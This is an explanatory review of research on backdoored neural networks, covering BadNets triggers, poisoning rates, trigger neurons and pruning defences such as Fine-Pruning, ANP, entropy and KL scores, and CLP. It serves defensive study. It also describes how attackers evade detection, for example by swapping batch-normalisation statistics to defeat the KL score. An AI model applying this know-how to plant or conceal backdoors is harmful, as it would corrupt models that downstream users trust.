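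Gu and colleagues then visualised the first-layer filters in two all-to-all networks, one for each trigger. Both networks appeared to have filters devoted to recognising the trigger, and they took this as a sign that deeper layers also represent the trigger in a few neurons. They judged the filters by appearance and didn't test whether removing them would stop the attack.

Such a filter can't produce an all-to-all backdoor by itself. If the trigger only added a fixed amount to each digit's score, triggered images of the digit that gained the most would keep their correct label, because that digit already had the highest score. The attack worked on all ten digits, so the trigger's effect on the last hidden layer must depend on which digit is in the image. A few neurons could still be responsible, perhaps ten that each detect the trigger together with one digit, but counting only first-layer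 filters would miss them.

The researchers also raised the share of triggered images in the training data from 10% to 33% and then 50%. The error on triggered images fell and the error on clean images rose, though both stayed at about 1% or less. Clean images don't contain the trigger, so the extra errors on them must come from training. Perhaps the triggered images changed neurons that clean images also use, or perhaps the clean images had less weight in the average loss. Either way, an attacker who wants to stay unnoticed has a reason to poison fewer images, however many neurons the backdoor uses.

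### Traffic signs

For the street signs, Gu and colleagues used Faster R-CNN, a system that finds objects in a photograph and classifies them, in this case as stop signs, speed limit signs or warning signs. The triggers were a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note. The researchers scaled the sticker to the size of the sign but didn't turn it to match the sign's angle. For each trigger, they trained one network to classify triggered stop signs as speed limit signs and another to give any triggered sign a random wrong label. These are the results for the stop sign attack:

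| Network | Accuracy on all clean signs | Accuracy on clean speed limit signs | Triggered stop signs classified as speed limit signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 90.0% | 88.3% | not reported |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Bomb | 87.1% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
| Flower | 90.2% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

The attack also worked outside the dataset. The researchers stuck a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, and the network classified their photograph of it as a speed limit sign with 95% confidence.

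With the bomb trigger, overall accuracy fell by 2.9 points, but accuracy on speed limit signs fell by 12. A user who checked each class separately would probably have noticed the larger drop, so this backdoor was stealthy only if users checked overall accuracy alone.

Gu and colleagues found no first-layer filters devoted to the trigger in these networks. In the last convolutional layer, which has 256 channels, they compared each neuron's average activation on clean images with its average on triggered ones. They found three groups of neurons that they described as "activated if and only if the backdoor is present in the image", and wrote that the trigger did not affect any of the other neurons. Liu and colleagues later cited this result as evidence that triggers activate neurons that are dormant on clean inputs.

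The maps are weaker evidence than this suggests because, like TAC, they measure how neurons respond to the trigger, and the researchers didn't remove the three groups to test whether the backdoor depended on them. The colour scale for the difference between the maps runs from −20 to 40, which suggests that the trigger raised some neurons' activations and lowered others'. There is also no map of an honest network's activations for images with the same stickers. Stickers reduced the honest network's accuracy from 90.0% to 82.0%, so they must change its activations too, and some of the neurons in the three groups might respond to an unusual yellow square even if the network had no backdoor.

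The maps also come from a single network, which was trained to give random wrong labels to images containing the yellow square. Its accuracy on clean images was 86.4%, which is 3.6 points below that of the network trained without a backdoor, so the first clear picture of backdoor neurons came from one of the less stealthy networks in the study.

### Why the layer matters

Gu and colleagues offered a partial explanation for the difference between digits and signs. On the digits, the trigger always covers the same pixels, so a single first-layer filter can match it. Road signs and the stickers on them appear at many sizes and angles. Early layers respond to simple features such as edges and patches of colour, and later layers combine these into shapes, so the network may build its trigger detector over several layers.

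Suppose three early channels detect yellow, square corners and red, and each outputs 1 when its feature is present and 0 otherwise. Clean warning signs turn on the yellow channel, rectangular signs turn on the corner channel, and stop signs turn on the red channel, so no early channel is specific to the trigger. A later neuron adds the three outputs and has a bias of −2, so it turns on only when all three features are present, as when a yellow square is stuck on a stop sign. A count of dedicated trigger neurons would then be zero in the early layer and one in the later layer, although both layers take part in the backdoor.

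A backdoor can also become less concentrated in later layers. *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models* (2021) describes a test on a digit network with the same numbers of convolutional channels and fully connected neurons as the one in *BadNets*. The trigger was a square in the bottom right corner. The researchers pruned neurons that were unusually sensitive to small, harmful changes, in one type of layer at a time:

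| Layers pruned | Neurons removed | ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 99.99% | 99.34% |
| Convolutional | 2 of 48 | 0.43% | 99.04% |
| Fully connected | 150 of 512 | 4.42% | 92.48% |

Removing two channels from the second convolutional layer was enough to disable the backdoor. In the fully connected layer, removing 29% of the neurons lowered clean accuracy by almost 7 points, and the attack succeeded slightly more often than before. The researchers suspect that for a simple trigger, the neurons most closely tied to the backdoor tend to be in the early layers. Part of the contrast comes from how the units are counted, since a channel is a grid of numbers and a fully connected neuron is just one number. The counts also depend on the pruning method, and a better choice of neurons might have disabled the backdoor with fewer than 150 removed.

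The same researchers put the backdoor into a network with only fully connected layers. Removing 560 of 2,000 neurons lowered the attack success rate to 1.93% and clean accuracy from 98.1% to 93.9%. This seems to count against the idea that a simple trigger leads to a concentrated backdoor. One neuron is enough to detect a fixed square, but this network seems to have used many more, unless the method removed many neurons unnecessarily.

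*Defending Against Backdoor Attacks by Layer-wise Feature Analysis* (Jebreel, Domingo-Ferrer and Li, 2023) compared triggered images with clean images of the target class, layer by layer, for six attacks on small photographs and German traffic signs. The two kinds of image differed most at some layer in the second half of the network, but not always at the last convolutional layer, where Gu and colleagues found their three groups. For a small patch on the German signs, the activations had become similar again by that layer. A triggered stop sign may by then activate many of the same neurons as a real speed limit sign, which would leave few neurons that fire only for the trigger.

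This could help explain why the three groups stood out so clearly in *BadNets*. The network in the maps had learned to give triggered signs random wrong labels, so those signs had no single class to resemble. *Backdoor Federated Learning by Poisoning Backdoor-Critical Layers* (2023) reports that the layers a backdoor depends on vary with the network's design, the data and the trigger's shape, and are more often deep ones.

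Gu and colleagues tried only simple triggers, either bright pixels or stickers. *FaceHack* (2020) used facial characteristics, such as a smile. These triggers strongly activated several neurons in the second-to-last layer, too many for a detection method that looks for a backdoor in a single neuron. This is only weak evidence that complex triggers need more neurons, because several neurons can still be a small share of a layer.

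### Amplifying the trigger neurons

Gu and colleagues also tested whether the backdoor would survive adapting the American network to Swedish signs. In their scenario, a user keeps the convolutional layers, resets the fully connected layers to random weights, and trains those layers on clean Swedish signs in five classes. On clean signs, the adapted network was 74.9% accurate, compared with 72.7% for an honest network adapted in the same way. On signs with the sticker, its accuracy was 61.6%, compared with 70.2% for the honest one. The neurons that had fired for the trigger on American signs also fired for it on Swedish ones.

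These neurons still mattered even though the new layers were trained without triggers. If a neuron outputs zero on every training image, its outgoing weights receive no gradient and stay close to their random starting values. When a sticker activates the neuron, the neuron adds a roughly random disturbance to the class scores, which would lower accuracy without favouring any class the attacker had chosen.

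The researchers reasoned that strengthening the trigger neurons would cause more errors on triggered signs without much effect on clean ones. They multiplied the weights leading into the three groups by a factor $k$ and adapted the network to Swedish signs again for each value of $k$.

| $k$ | Accuracy on clean signs | Accuracy on triggered signs | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.9% | 61.6% | 13.3 points |
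| 10 | 71.3% | 49.7% | 21.6 points |
| 20 | 68.3% | 45.1% | 23.2 points |
| 30 | 65.3% | 40.5% | 24.8 points |
| 50 | 62.4% | 34.3% | 28.1 points |
| 70 | 60.8% | 32.8% | 28.0 points |
| 100 | 59.4% | 30.8% | 28.6 points |

At $k=20$, accuracy fell by 16.5 points on triggered signs and by 6.6 on clean ones. (The paper's text gives the clean loss as 3%, but its table shows 6.6 points, or 4.4 compared with the honest network.) Between $k=50$ and $k=100$, accuracy on triggered and clean signs fell by almost the same amount, so the attacker gained very little from the extra amplification.

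If the three groups had really been silent on clean signs, clean accuracy should not have fallen at all. In the journal version of 2019, Gu and colleagues write that they multiplied the neurons' biases by $k$ as well as their incoming weights. For a ReLU neuron with incoming weights $w$, inputs $h$ and bias $b$, this gives

$$\max\big(0,\;k\,(w\cdot h+b)\big) = k\,\max(0,\;w\cdot h+b)$$

A neuron whose output is zero therefore stays at zero for every $k$. Since clean accuracy did fall, at least some of these neurons must have been active on some clean Swedish signs. The earlier version of the paper mentions amplifying only the weights, which could have turned neurons on. For example, with $w\cdot h = 1$ and $b=-2$, a neuron is off at $k=1$ but outputs 18 at $k=20$. If the journal version describes the procedure correctly, even the neurons that first inspired the claim were not completely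 separate from clean behaviour.

Average activations can hide this kind of overlap. A neuron that outputs 40 on one clean image in 100 and zero on the rest averages 0.4, which is nearly invisible on a colour scale that runs from 0 to 50. At $k=20$, its output on that one image would be 800.

The amplification experiment is the only one in *BadNets* that changes the trigger neurons directly, but the researchers didn't amplify an equal number of other neurons for comparison. Multiplying almost any group by 100 would probably do some harm. The much steeper fall in accuracy on triggered signs at low values of $k$ suggests that the three groups did have a special role, though it doesn't show that the backdoor needed them. The researchers also didn't report the amplified network's accuracy on clean American signs, so the neurons may have been less active on the kind of sign they were trained on.

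At the end of the paper, Gu and colleagues suggest looking for backdoors in the parts of a network that never become active during validation. This search would miss any trigger neuron that occasionally fires on a clean image, and the fall in clean accuracy suggests that some do.

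## Faces, speech and signs: removing neurons that clean inputs leave idle

The activation maps in *BadNets* showed that some neurons respond to the trigger, but not that the backdoor depends on them. In 2018, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, who had co-written that paper, tested this with Kang Liu by removing neurons from three backdoored networks and measuring how often the attacks still worked. Their method, Fine-Pruning, was the first defence built on the idea that a backdoor sits in neurons the network doesn't need for clean inputs.

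### Three backdoored networks

The face network, a DeepID model, recognised 1,283 people. Its trigger was a particular pair of sunglasses, which made it identify any wearer as one chosen person. The speech network, an AlexNet, recognised spoken digits from pictures of their sound frequencies. A noise pattern made it classify each digit as the next one. The third network was a Faster R-CNN for traffic signs, as in *BadNets*. Its trigger was a Post-it note, and the attacker wanted any wrong answer rather than a specific one.

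| Network | Trigger | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | sunglasses | 97.8% | 100% |
| Speech | background noise | 99% | 77% |
| Signs | Post-it note | 85% | 99.2% |

The ASR for signs is on a different scale from the other two because it measures relative loss of accuracy, the metric used for attacks meant to cause any wrong answer. Even a network without a backdoor would not score zero, and the one in *BadNets* would score about 9%.

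### Pruning the idlest neurons first

Liu and colleagues mapped the activations of the face and speech networks and again found neurons that were idle on clean inputs but responded to the trigger. A defender can't make the second half of that comparison without knowing the trigger, but can look for idle neurons using clean data alone. The pruning defence works like this:

1. Run clean validation data through the network and record each neuron's average activation.
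2. Rank the neurons in the last convolutional layer from least to most active.
3. Remove the least active neuron and measure accuracy on the validation data again.
4. Continue up the ranking until accuracy falls below a threshold chosen in advance.

They pruned only the last convolutional layer because its neurons respond to fewer inputs than neurons in earlier layers do, so removing them changes the network's behavior more.

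The pruning went through roughly three phases. At first it removed neurons that neither clean nor triggered inputs activated, and nothing changed. Then it removed neurons that were active only for the trigger, and the attack success rate fell while clean accuracy held. Finally it removed neurons needed for clean inputs, so clean accuracy dropped and the defence stopped.

The attack success rate fell sharply once the defence had removed 68% to 82% of the layer's neurons, depending on the network, while clean accuracy was still close to its original level. This is much better evidence than the maps in *BadNets* because it shows that removing certain neurons stops the attack and leaves normal behaviour almost intact.

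A defender can't see when the attack fails, however, and has to keep pruning until clean accuracy suffers. When Liu and colleagues stopped after a drop of just over 4%, the attack success rate had fallen from 99% to 0% for faces, from 77% to 13% for speech and from 98% to 35% for signs. (The starting figures for faces and signs vary by about a point between the paper's experiments.)

A 4% loss of accuracy can fall entirely on a small group of people, because neurons that matter to only a few classes can have low average activation. If a channel outputs 10 for one of the 1,283 people and zero for everyone else, its average is below 0.01 and the defence will remove it early. Failing to recognise that person lowers accuracy by less than 0.1 points, so the network could become unable to recognise about 51 people before the defence stopped.

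The speech result also shows that a backdoor can need idle neurons and still use others. The noise makes the network label a 3 as a 4 and a 4 as a 5, so the network must still recognize the spoken digit, presumably with the neurons it uses for clean recordings. Pruning the idle neurons probably removed the part of the backdoor that detects the noise.

### How many of the pruned neurons mattered

The last convolutional layer of the speech network has 256 channels, so removing 68% to 82% of them would mean removing 174 to 210. Most of these channels may have done nothing at all, so the count doesn't tell us the backdoor's size. In *Neural Cleanse* (2019), Wang, Yao and colleagues reconstructed the trigger from the network's behaviour and first pruned the neurons that responded to it most. In four image classifiers, including a DeepID network trained on the same collection of faces, they had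 to remove at most 8% of the last convolutional layer to bring the attack success rate below 1%, and clean accuracy fell by less than 0.8 points. Their trigger was a white square, so the comparison with the sunglasses isn't exact, but it suggests that pruning idle neurons first removes far more neurons than necessary.

The order of the phases is also a little odd. The ranking uses only clean inputs, so it can't distinguish a neuron that never fires from one that fires only for the trigger, since both average zero on those inputs. Suppose 200 channels are idle on clean inputs and 20 of them carry the backdoor. The defence would remove the 200 in no particular order. If the attack fails after losing half of its 20 channels, that should happen after about 96 removals, roughly midway through the idle group.

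The attacks survived a long stretch of pruning and then suddenly failed, for two likely reasons. A backdoor may keep working until nearly all of its neurons are gone, and in the example the last of the 20 would go at about the 191st removal. Or backdoor neurons may fire slightly on clean inputs, so that pruning removes the truly dead neurons first.

*Neural Cleanse* reports evidence for both, though from the second-to-last layer of the whole network rather than the last convolutional layer. The attack still worked when the researchers switched off all but the 1% of neurons in that layer that responded most to the trigger. But in a classifier of German traffic signs, they had to remove almost 30% of the layer to stop the attack, so other neurons could evidently take over. The top neurons were also active on clean images, though less so. In the face network, their average activation was 137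 on clean images and 1,172 on triggered ones.

That layer of the face network has only 160 neurons, and Wang, Yao and colleagues describe clean and backdoor neurons there as "heavily mixed". Pruning the layer until the attack success rate fell to 1.6% cut clean accuracy from 97.6% to 81.4%. A backdoor can therefore look separate from normal behaviour in some layers of a network but not in others.

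### What fine-tuning adds

Fine-Pruning prunes the network and then fine-tunes what remains on clean data. The table gives the attack success rate after each defence, and the clean accuracy before and after the full procedure.

| Network | No defence | Pruning alone | Fine-tuning alone | Fine-Pruning | Clean accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 97.8% → 97.8% |
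| Speech | 77% | 13% | 43.5% | 2% | 99.0% → 98.8% |
| Signs | 99% | 35% | 92% | 29% | 84.9% → 87.3% |

The clearest benefit is to clean accuracy. Pruning alone lowered it by about 4 points, and fine-tuning recovered nearly all of that loss or more. The sign network ended up 2.4 points more accurate than it started. The attacker had trained it on a mislabelled copy of every image, so it probably had room to improve. The remaining ASR of 29% on signs means the network classified about 62% of triggered signs correctly, compared with fewer than 1% before the defence.

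Liu and colleagues argue that fine-tuning alone works poorly because, by the gradient rule described earlier, clean training doesn't change neurons that clean inputs leave idle. *BAN* (2024), which proposes a later defence, gives the same explanation. On this account, pruning complements fine-tuning by removing the neurons that fine-tuning leaves unchanged.

The sign network fits the idea that backdoor neurons stay idle on clean inputs well, but the face network doesn't. Fine-tuning alone, without any pruning, removed the face network's backdoor completely. It also lowered the attack success rate on speech by more than 30 points. If the backdoor neurons had been idle on every clean input, fine-tuning should have left their own weights unchanged. They may have fired on some clean faces. Fine-tuning may also have changed earlier layers, which clean faces do use, so that the sunglasses no longer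 activated the backdoor neurons in later layers.

The result for faces is also hard to reproduce. When Wang, Yao and colleagues fine-tuned their DeepID network on clean images, the attack success rate was still 95%. They made one pass through a tenth of the training data, whereas Liu and colleagues continued until the network stopped improving. The difference in results may come from the length of training or from the trigger.

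*Neural Cleanse* also covers two face networks that other researchers had backdoored by choosing particular neurons and designing a trigger to excite them, so these backdoors should be unusually concentrated. Fine-tuning on clean images lowered the attack success rates from 99.9% to 11% and from 97.6% to 0%. Wang, Yao and colleagues suggest that this training reset a few key neurons, which could happen only if those neurons were active on clean images. A backdoor can thus be concentrated in neurons that clean images do not leave idle, and a defence that removes only idle neurons would miss it.

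*Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* (2024) explains why fine-tuning fails to remove backdoors without appealing to idle neurons. Fine-tuning only lowers the loss on clean inputs, and a backdoored network already does well on those. The weights can therefore stay in a region where the backdoor works, even if the defender has all the clean training data. Moving the weights further from their starting point weakened the backdoors in that study. This explanation would hold whether a backdoor used five neurons or every neuron in the layer, so a backdoor surviving fine-tuning is poor evidence that it sits in idle neurons.

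Liu and colleagues had similarly pointed out that fine-tuning starts from weights chosen by the attacker, so a backdoor could survive if training can settle on nearby weights that preserve it. They suggested adding random noise to the weights before fine-tuning. Enough noise would erase the backdoor, but fine-tuning would then amount to training the network from scratch.

Fine-tuning after pruning can restore a backdoor. Iwahana and colleagues pruned neurons using their own estimate of the trigger-activated change, then fine-tuned the networks on clean data. For a patch trigger on German traffic signs, pruning lowered the attack success rate from 100% to 0.3%, and fine-tuning raised it to 98.8%. Across six attacks on each of two datasets, the rate rose during fine-tuning in seven of the 12 cases and fell in five.

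The clean images contained no trigger, so the network can't have relearned the backdoor from them. Most of what the backdoor needed must have survived the pruning, and fine-tuning repaired the missing connection while restoring normal performance. A low attack success rate immediately after pruning shows that the removed neurons were necessary at that moment, but other neurons may still carry much of the backdoor.

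### When clean inputs use the same neurons

Liu and colleagues designed backdoors that share neurons with clean behaviour, and pruning alone could not remove them without badly damaging the network. These backdoors were the first evidence that a backdoor does not need separate neurons like those seen in *BadNets*.

They also allow a test of the researchers' explanation for fine-tuning. If clean inputs activate the backdoor's neurons, fine-tuning should be able to change them and work better than on an ordinary backdoor. On signs, fine-tuning alone lowered the attack success rate from 90% to 42% for the shared backdoor, but only from 99% to 92% for the ordinary one. On speech, it worked slightly worse on the shared backdoor, lowering the rate from 78% to 52%, compared with 77% to 43.5% for the ordinary one. Fine-tuning completely removed both face backdoors, so they don't show whether it works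 better on a shared one, and the evidence for the explanation comes mostly from the sign network.

Fine-Pruning lowered the attack success rate of the shared backdoors to 0% for faces and speech and to 37% for signs. For speech, Liu and colleagues scored each defence by subtracting the attack success rate from clean accuracy. Fine-tuning alone scored 0.56 against the ordinary backdoor and 0.47 against the shared one, while Fine-Pruning scored 0.97 and 0.99. Fine-Pruning is therefore the better choice against either kind of backdoor, but only for the attacks in this comparison. In tests by Iwahana and colleagues, it left average attack success rates of 20% on CIFAR-10 and 65% on German traffic signs.

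Later papers still use the idle-neuron criterion. *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models* uses the same assumption to explain why small, harmful changes to the weights reveal backdoor neurons. If such a change switches on a normally idle neuron, the network shows the backdoor's behaviour without the trigger. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) includes Fine-Pruning in its comparison of methods for models that describe images and answer questions about them. The researchers remove between 10% and 95% of the neurons in a small trained add-on, starting with the most idle, and allow a loss of at most 2.5% in clean performance.

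Pruning idle neurons fails to remove some backdoors even when the attacker has no control over training. *Temporal Poisoning* (2026) reports that this pruning barely weakened a backdoor in networks whose neurons communicate by brief pulses, and attributes this to the trigger using neurons that clean inputs also activate.

The need to stay hidden can't have forced the ordinary face and speech backdoors into idle neurons, because versions that shared neurons with clean inputs were almost as accurate on those inputs. Compared with the ordinary backdoors, the shared versions lowered clean accuracy by 0.4 points on faces, 0.2 on speech and 2.9 on signs. A user would hardly notice the first two losses but might notice the loss on signs, where the attack also became less reliable. The idle neurons in the face and speech networks were spare capacity, and ordinary training on poisoned data used them.

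## Image classifiers: counting and locating backdoor neurons

When Liu and colleagues pruned idle neurons, they had to remove more than two thirds of a layer before the attacks failed, probably because their ranking did not separate dead neurons from backdoor neurons. Between 2021 and 2024, other researchers found better rankings and applied them to whole networks. Removing two neurons was then enough to stop the easiest attacks.

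Most of this work used ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs. *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models* reports that the network has 4,810 neurons and 11 million weights. The neurons are the 4,800 convolutional channels and the ten class scores.

### How few neurons a defender has to remove

The lowest counts come from the 2022 study of pre-activations by Zheng and colleagues. They poisoned 10% of the training data, ranked the neurons of each backdoored network by a score, and loosened the pruning threshold until the attack success rate fell below 10%. They did this with two scores of their own, called the entropy score and the KL score here, and with a third from adversarial neuron pruning (ANP). The last attack in the table uses Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes.

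| Attack | Trigger | Removed, entropy score | Removed, KL score | Removed, ANP | Lowest count as share of network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | small patch | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0.04% |
| BadNets, all-to-all | small patch, each class becomes the next | 7 | 10 | 235 | 0.15% |
| Blended | pattern mixed into the whole image | 2 | 2 | 27 | 0.04% |
| Clean-label | small patch, training labels left correct | 19 | 71 | 256 | 0.40% |
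| Reflection | faint reflection | 79 | 6 | 186 | 0.12% |
| Input-aware | different for every image | 10 | 6 | 36 | 0.12% |
| WaNet | slight warping | 43 | 13 | 3 | 0.06% |
| Sample-specific | invisible, different for every image | 5 | 5 | 7 | 0.10% |

At the lowest counts of removed neurons, clean accuracy fell by at most 0.3 percentage points, so these neurons contributed little to accuracy on clean inputs. A channel in ResNet-18 has at most 512 × 9 = 4,608 incoming weights, so two channels hold less than 0.1% of the network's weights.

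Each count is an upper limit on the number of backdoor neurons, because a poor ranking includes neurons unrelated to the backdoor. WaNet took 43 removals with the entropy score but only 3 with ANP. The all-to-all attack took 7 with the entropy score but 235 with ANP, and those 235 removals cut clean accuracy to 80%. The lowest count for each attack is therefore the best estimate, though a perfect ranking might need fewer removals.

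The counts also don't include every neuron that takes part in the backdoor. Suppose 50 early channels each detect a piece of the trigger and pass their results to two later channels, which raise the target class's score. Removing the two later channels stops the attack, although all 52 took part in it. The table therefore gives the number of neurons at the backdoor's narrowest known point.

Other researchers removed many more neurons for the same kinds of attack. Li, Lyu and colleagues tested 12 attacks on ResNet-18 in *Reconstructive Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense* (2023). They removed between 28 and 155 neurons with their own method, RNP, and between 42 and 199 with ANP. Across both methods, this was 0.6% to 4.1% of the network. For the BadNets patch, ANP removed 94 neurons in their test and 4 in the test by Zheng and colleagues.

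Most of the gap probably comes from the stopping rule. Zheng and colleagues stopped when the attack failed, which a defender without the trigger can't observe. Li, Lyu and colleagues used rules that a defender could follow, and with RNP they pruned until clean accuracy had dropped by about 2%. Their figures for the BadNets patch show how far such a rule can overshoot:

| Neurons removed | ASR | Clean accuracy |
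|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 93.4% |
| 11 | 95.5% | 92.8% |
| 23 | 81% | 92.8% |
| 41 | 0.2% | 92.2% |
| 178 | 0% | 86.9% |

Most of the drop in the attack success rate came from 18 neurons, the 24th through the 41st, and perhaps from just a few of them.

Li, Lyu and colleagues concluded from their counts that complex attacks create more backdoor neurons. That would support the idea that backdoors are concentrated because their triggers are simple. But a count that depends on clean accuracy is a poor measure of the backdoor's size, and the lower counts don't fit the conclusion well. WaNet warps the whole image and has no fixed patch for a single neuron to match, yet removing three neurons stopped it. The clean-label attack uses an ordinary patch, and stopping it took 19 removals, the most of any attack. These counts are upper limits, so a better ranking of the neurons might reduce the 19, but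 WaNet would still need no more than three. At least one complicated trigger therefore depends on almost as few neurons as a patch does.

The all-to-all attack relies on the network's normal ability to recognise the object. Removing seven neurons still lowered the attack success rate from 94% to 2% without reducing clean accuracy, so this probably removed only the part that detects the trigger, as in the speech network.

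### Where the backdoor neurons sit

The convolutional layers of ResNet-18 form four stages, with 64 channels per layer in the first and 512 in the last. Li, Lyu and colleagues tried to remove the BadNets patch backdoor with RNP limited to one stage at a time. The shares below assume four convolutional layers per stage.

| Where they pruned | Neurons removed | Share of channels there | ASR | Clean accuracy |
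|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0 | 0% | 100% | 93.4% |
| Stage 1 | 56 | 22% | 10.0% | 73.4% |
| Stage 2 | 67 | 13% | 9.4% | 88.6% |
| Stage 3 | 62 | 6% | 9.0% | 93.1% |
| Stage 4 | 55 | 3% | 6.5% | 93.6% |
| All stages | 41 | 0.9% | 0.2% | 92.2% |

Pruning any one stage nearly stopped the attack, so the backdoor spans the whole network. Pruning the first stage also lowered clean accuracy by 20 points, while pruning the last stage didn't lower it at all. These results fit Gu and colleagues' explanation for traffic signs, that the network builds its trigger detector over several layers.

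In the small digit network described earlier, by contrast, removing two early channels was enough. Digits are simpler than photographs, and the trigger lay on a background that was otherwise always dark. RNP may also rank early neurons badly, in which case a different method could stop the attack in the first stage with less damage to the network.

### Neurons that small weight changes switch on

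The methods developed between 2021 and 2024 look for backdoor neurons without knowing the trigger, and they all treat the typical one as strong and selective. A strong neuron greatly raises the target class's score when active. A selective neuron responds to the trigger and little else, so it is mostly inactive on clean inputs.

ANP, from 2021, relies on silence and strength. It multiplies each neuron's incoming weights by $1+\delta$ and its bias by $1+\xi$, and searches for the small changes that most increase the loss on clean images:

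$$\max_{\delta,\,\xi\,\in\,[-\epsilon,\,\epsilon]^n} L\big((1+\delta)\odot w,\;(1+\xi)\odot b\big)$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the largest change allowed and $n$ is the number of neurons. *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models* compares a clean network with two backdoored ones. For the same $\epsilon$, the backdoored networks misclassified more images, mostly as the attacker's target class, even though no image contained the trigger.

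Suppose a backdoor neuron receives a weighted sum of 2 on a clean image and has a bias of −2.1. The total is −0.1, so a ReLU neuron outputs zero. With $\epsilon = 0.4$, the weighted sum can rise to 2.8 and the bias can shrink to −1.26, so the neuron outputs 1.54. If the neuron strongly affects the network's output, this may be enough to change the answer. With a bias of −10, the same changes would leave the total at −3.2 and the neuron would still output zero. ANP can therefore miss a backdoor neuron whose bias is too negative for these changes to activate it.

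In networks like ResNet-18, batch normalisation rescales each channel to a standard average and spread, then applies a learned scale and shift. The rescaling would cancel changes to the weights, so ANP changes the learned scale and shift instead.

To choose which neurons to prune, ANP gives each one a mask $m_k$ between 0 and 1 that multiplies its weights. It then looks for masks that keep the loss on clean images low both with and without the harmful changes:

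$$\min_{m\in[0,1]^n}\Big[\alpha\,L(m\odot w,\,b) + (1-\alpha)\max_{\delta,\,\xi}L\big((m+\delta)\odot w,\,(1+\xi)\odot b\big)\Big]$$

The constant $\alpha$ balances the two aims, and the researchers set it to 0.2. If small changes can activate a neuron, masking it lowers the right-hand loss. If that neuron is also unnecessary for classifying clean images, masking it barely raises the left-hand loss, so its mask falls towards zero. Finally, ANP removes every neuron with a mask below 0.2.

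With 500 clean images, ANP removed 233 neurons, about 5% of the network. This lowered the success rate of a blended attack from 100% to 0.5%, and clean accuracy from 94.8% to 93.4%. When the researchers used ten steps instead of one to search for harmful changes, ANP removed 296 neurons but left the attack success rate at 31%. They explain that strong changes make many ordinary neurons look sensitive too.

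### Two-humped distributions

Zheng and colleagues looked at each neuron's pre-activation, which is its value before the nonlinear function. For a channel, they took the largest value in the grid. Over many clean images, these values usually form a single hump that resembles a normal distribution. In a backdoor neuron, triggered images form another hump some distance away. If $\rho$ is the poisoning rate, the distribution over the whole training set is roughly

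$$(1-\rho)\,\mathcal{N}(\mu,\sigma^2) + \rho\,\mathcal{N}(\hat\mu,\hat\sigma^2)$$

with the mean and variance of the clean images on the left and those of the triggered images on the right.

The entropy score is for defenders who have the poisoned training set but don't know which images are poisoned. They rescale each neuron's values to a variance of 1 and compute the differential entropy, $-\int p(z)\ln p(z)\,dz$. Among all distributions with the same variance, the normal distribution has the highest entropy, so a neuron whose values form two humps scores lower than one whose values form a single hump.

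The KL score is for defenders who have only the network and some clean images. During training, batch normalisation records the mean $\tilde\mu$ and standard deviation $\tilde\sigma$ of each channel, and those records include the poisoned images. The defender computes the same quantities, $\mu$ and $\sigma$, on clean images and measures the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another:

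$$D = \ln\frac{\tilde\sigma}{\sigma} + \frac{\sigma^2+(\mu-\tilde\mu)^2}{2\tilde\sigma^2} - \frac12$$

For simplicity, this made-up example uses a neuron that outputs a single number instead of a grid. Its values have a mean of 0 on clean images and 8 on triggered images, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases.

| | Entropy score | KL score |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron that ignores the trigger | 1.42 | 0 |
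| Backdoor neuron, 10% poisoning | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| Backdoor neuron, 1% poisoning | 1.23 | 0.05 |

Both signals weaken when poisoning is rare, and the KL score weakens more. In either method, the defender prunes neurons whose score differs from their layer's average by more than three standard deviations in the suspicious direction.

Pruning by entropy lowered the success rate of the BadNets patch attack from 100% to 0.9% and left clean accuracy at 93.9%. Pruning by the KL score lowered the success rate of the input-aware attack from 97.9% to 0.6%, while clean accuracy fell from 93.9% to 93.2%. The KL method used 500 clean images in this comparison, but ten were enough for three other attacks.

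These scores depend on how far the trigger moves a neuron from its usual range, so a neuron that is active on every clean image can score as high as one that is usually silent. Like TAC, they measure only how a neuron responds, so the evidence that the backdoor depends on these neurons comes from the pruning.

An attacker can evade the KL score without changing the backdoor. Zheng and colleagues point out that someone with access to the finished network can replace the recorded means and standard deviations with clean ones, then adjust the learned scale and shift to compensate. Every output stays the same and the backdoor stays in the same neurons, but the KL score no longer detects them.

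### Large responses to small changes

In another 2022 study, Zheng and colleagues found suspect neurons from the weights alone. Their method, channel Lipschitzness-based pruning (CLP), is based on the observation that a small trigger has a large effect. A function's Lipschitz constant is the largest possible ratio of the change in its output to the change in its input. If a patch changes an image by a distance of 2 and a channel's output by 10, that channel's Lipschitz constant is at least 5.

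Computing the exact constant is hard, but the weights give an upper bound. For channel $k$ of layer $l$ in a network with ReLU neurons,

$$\lVert F_k^{(l)}\rVert_{\mathrm{Lip}} \;\le\; \lVert w_k^{(l)}\rVert \prod_{i=1}^{l-1}\sigma\big(W^{(i)}\big)$$

where $\sigma(W^{(i)})$ is the largest factor by which layer $i$ can stretch its input. All channels in a layer share the product on the right, so CLP needs to compare only their own weights, after merging them with the batch normalisation that follows. It prunes channels whose value is more than $u$ standard deviations above the average of their layer, with $u=3$ for CIFAR-10.

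In a ResNet-18 with the BadNets patch, most channels with extreme TAC also had unusually high bounds. Against a blended attack, CLP lowered the attack success rate from 99.6% to 1.9% and clean accuracy from 94.2% to 94.1%. It used no images and took three seconds on an ordinary processor.

A high Lipschitz constant can reveal a backdoor channel only if the backdoor is concentrated in a few channels. Suppose the same patch moved 100 channels by 1 each instead of one channel by 10. The layer's output would move equally far, since √100 × 1 = 10, but each channel would need a Lipschitz constant of only 0.5, so none would stand out.

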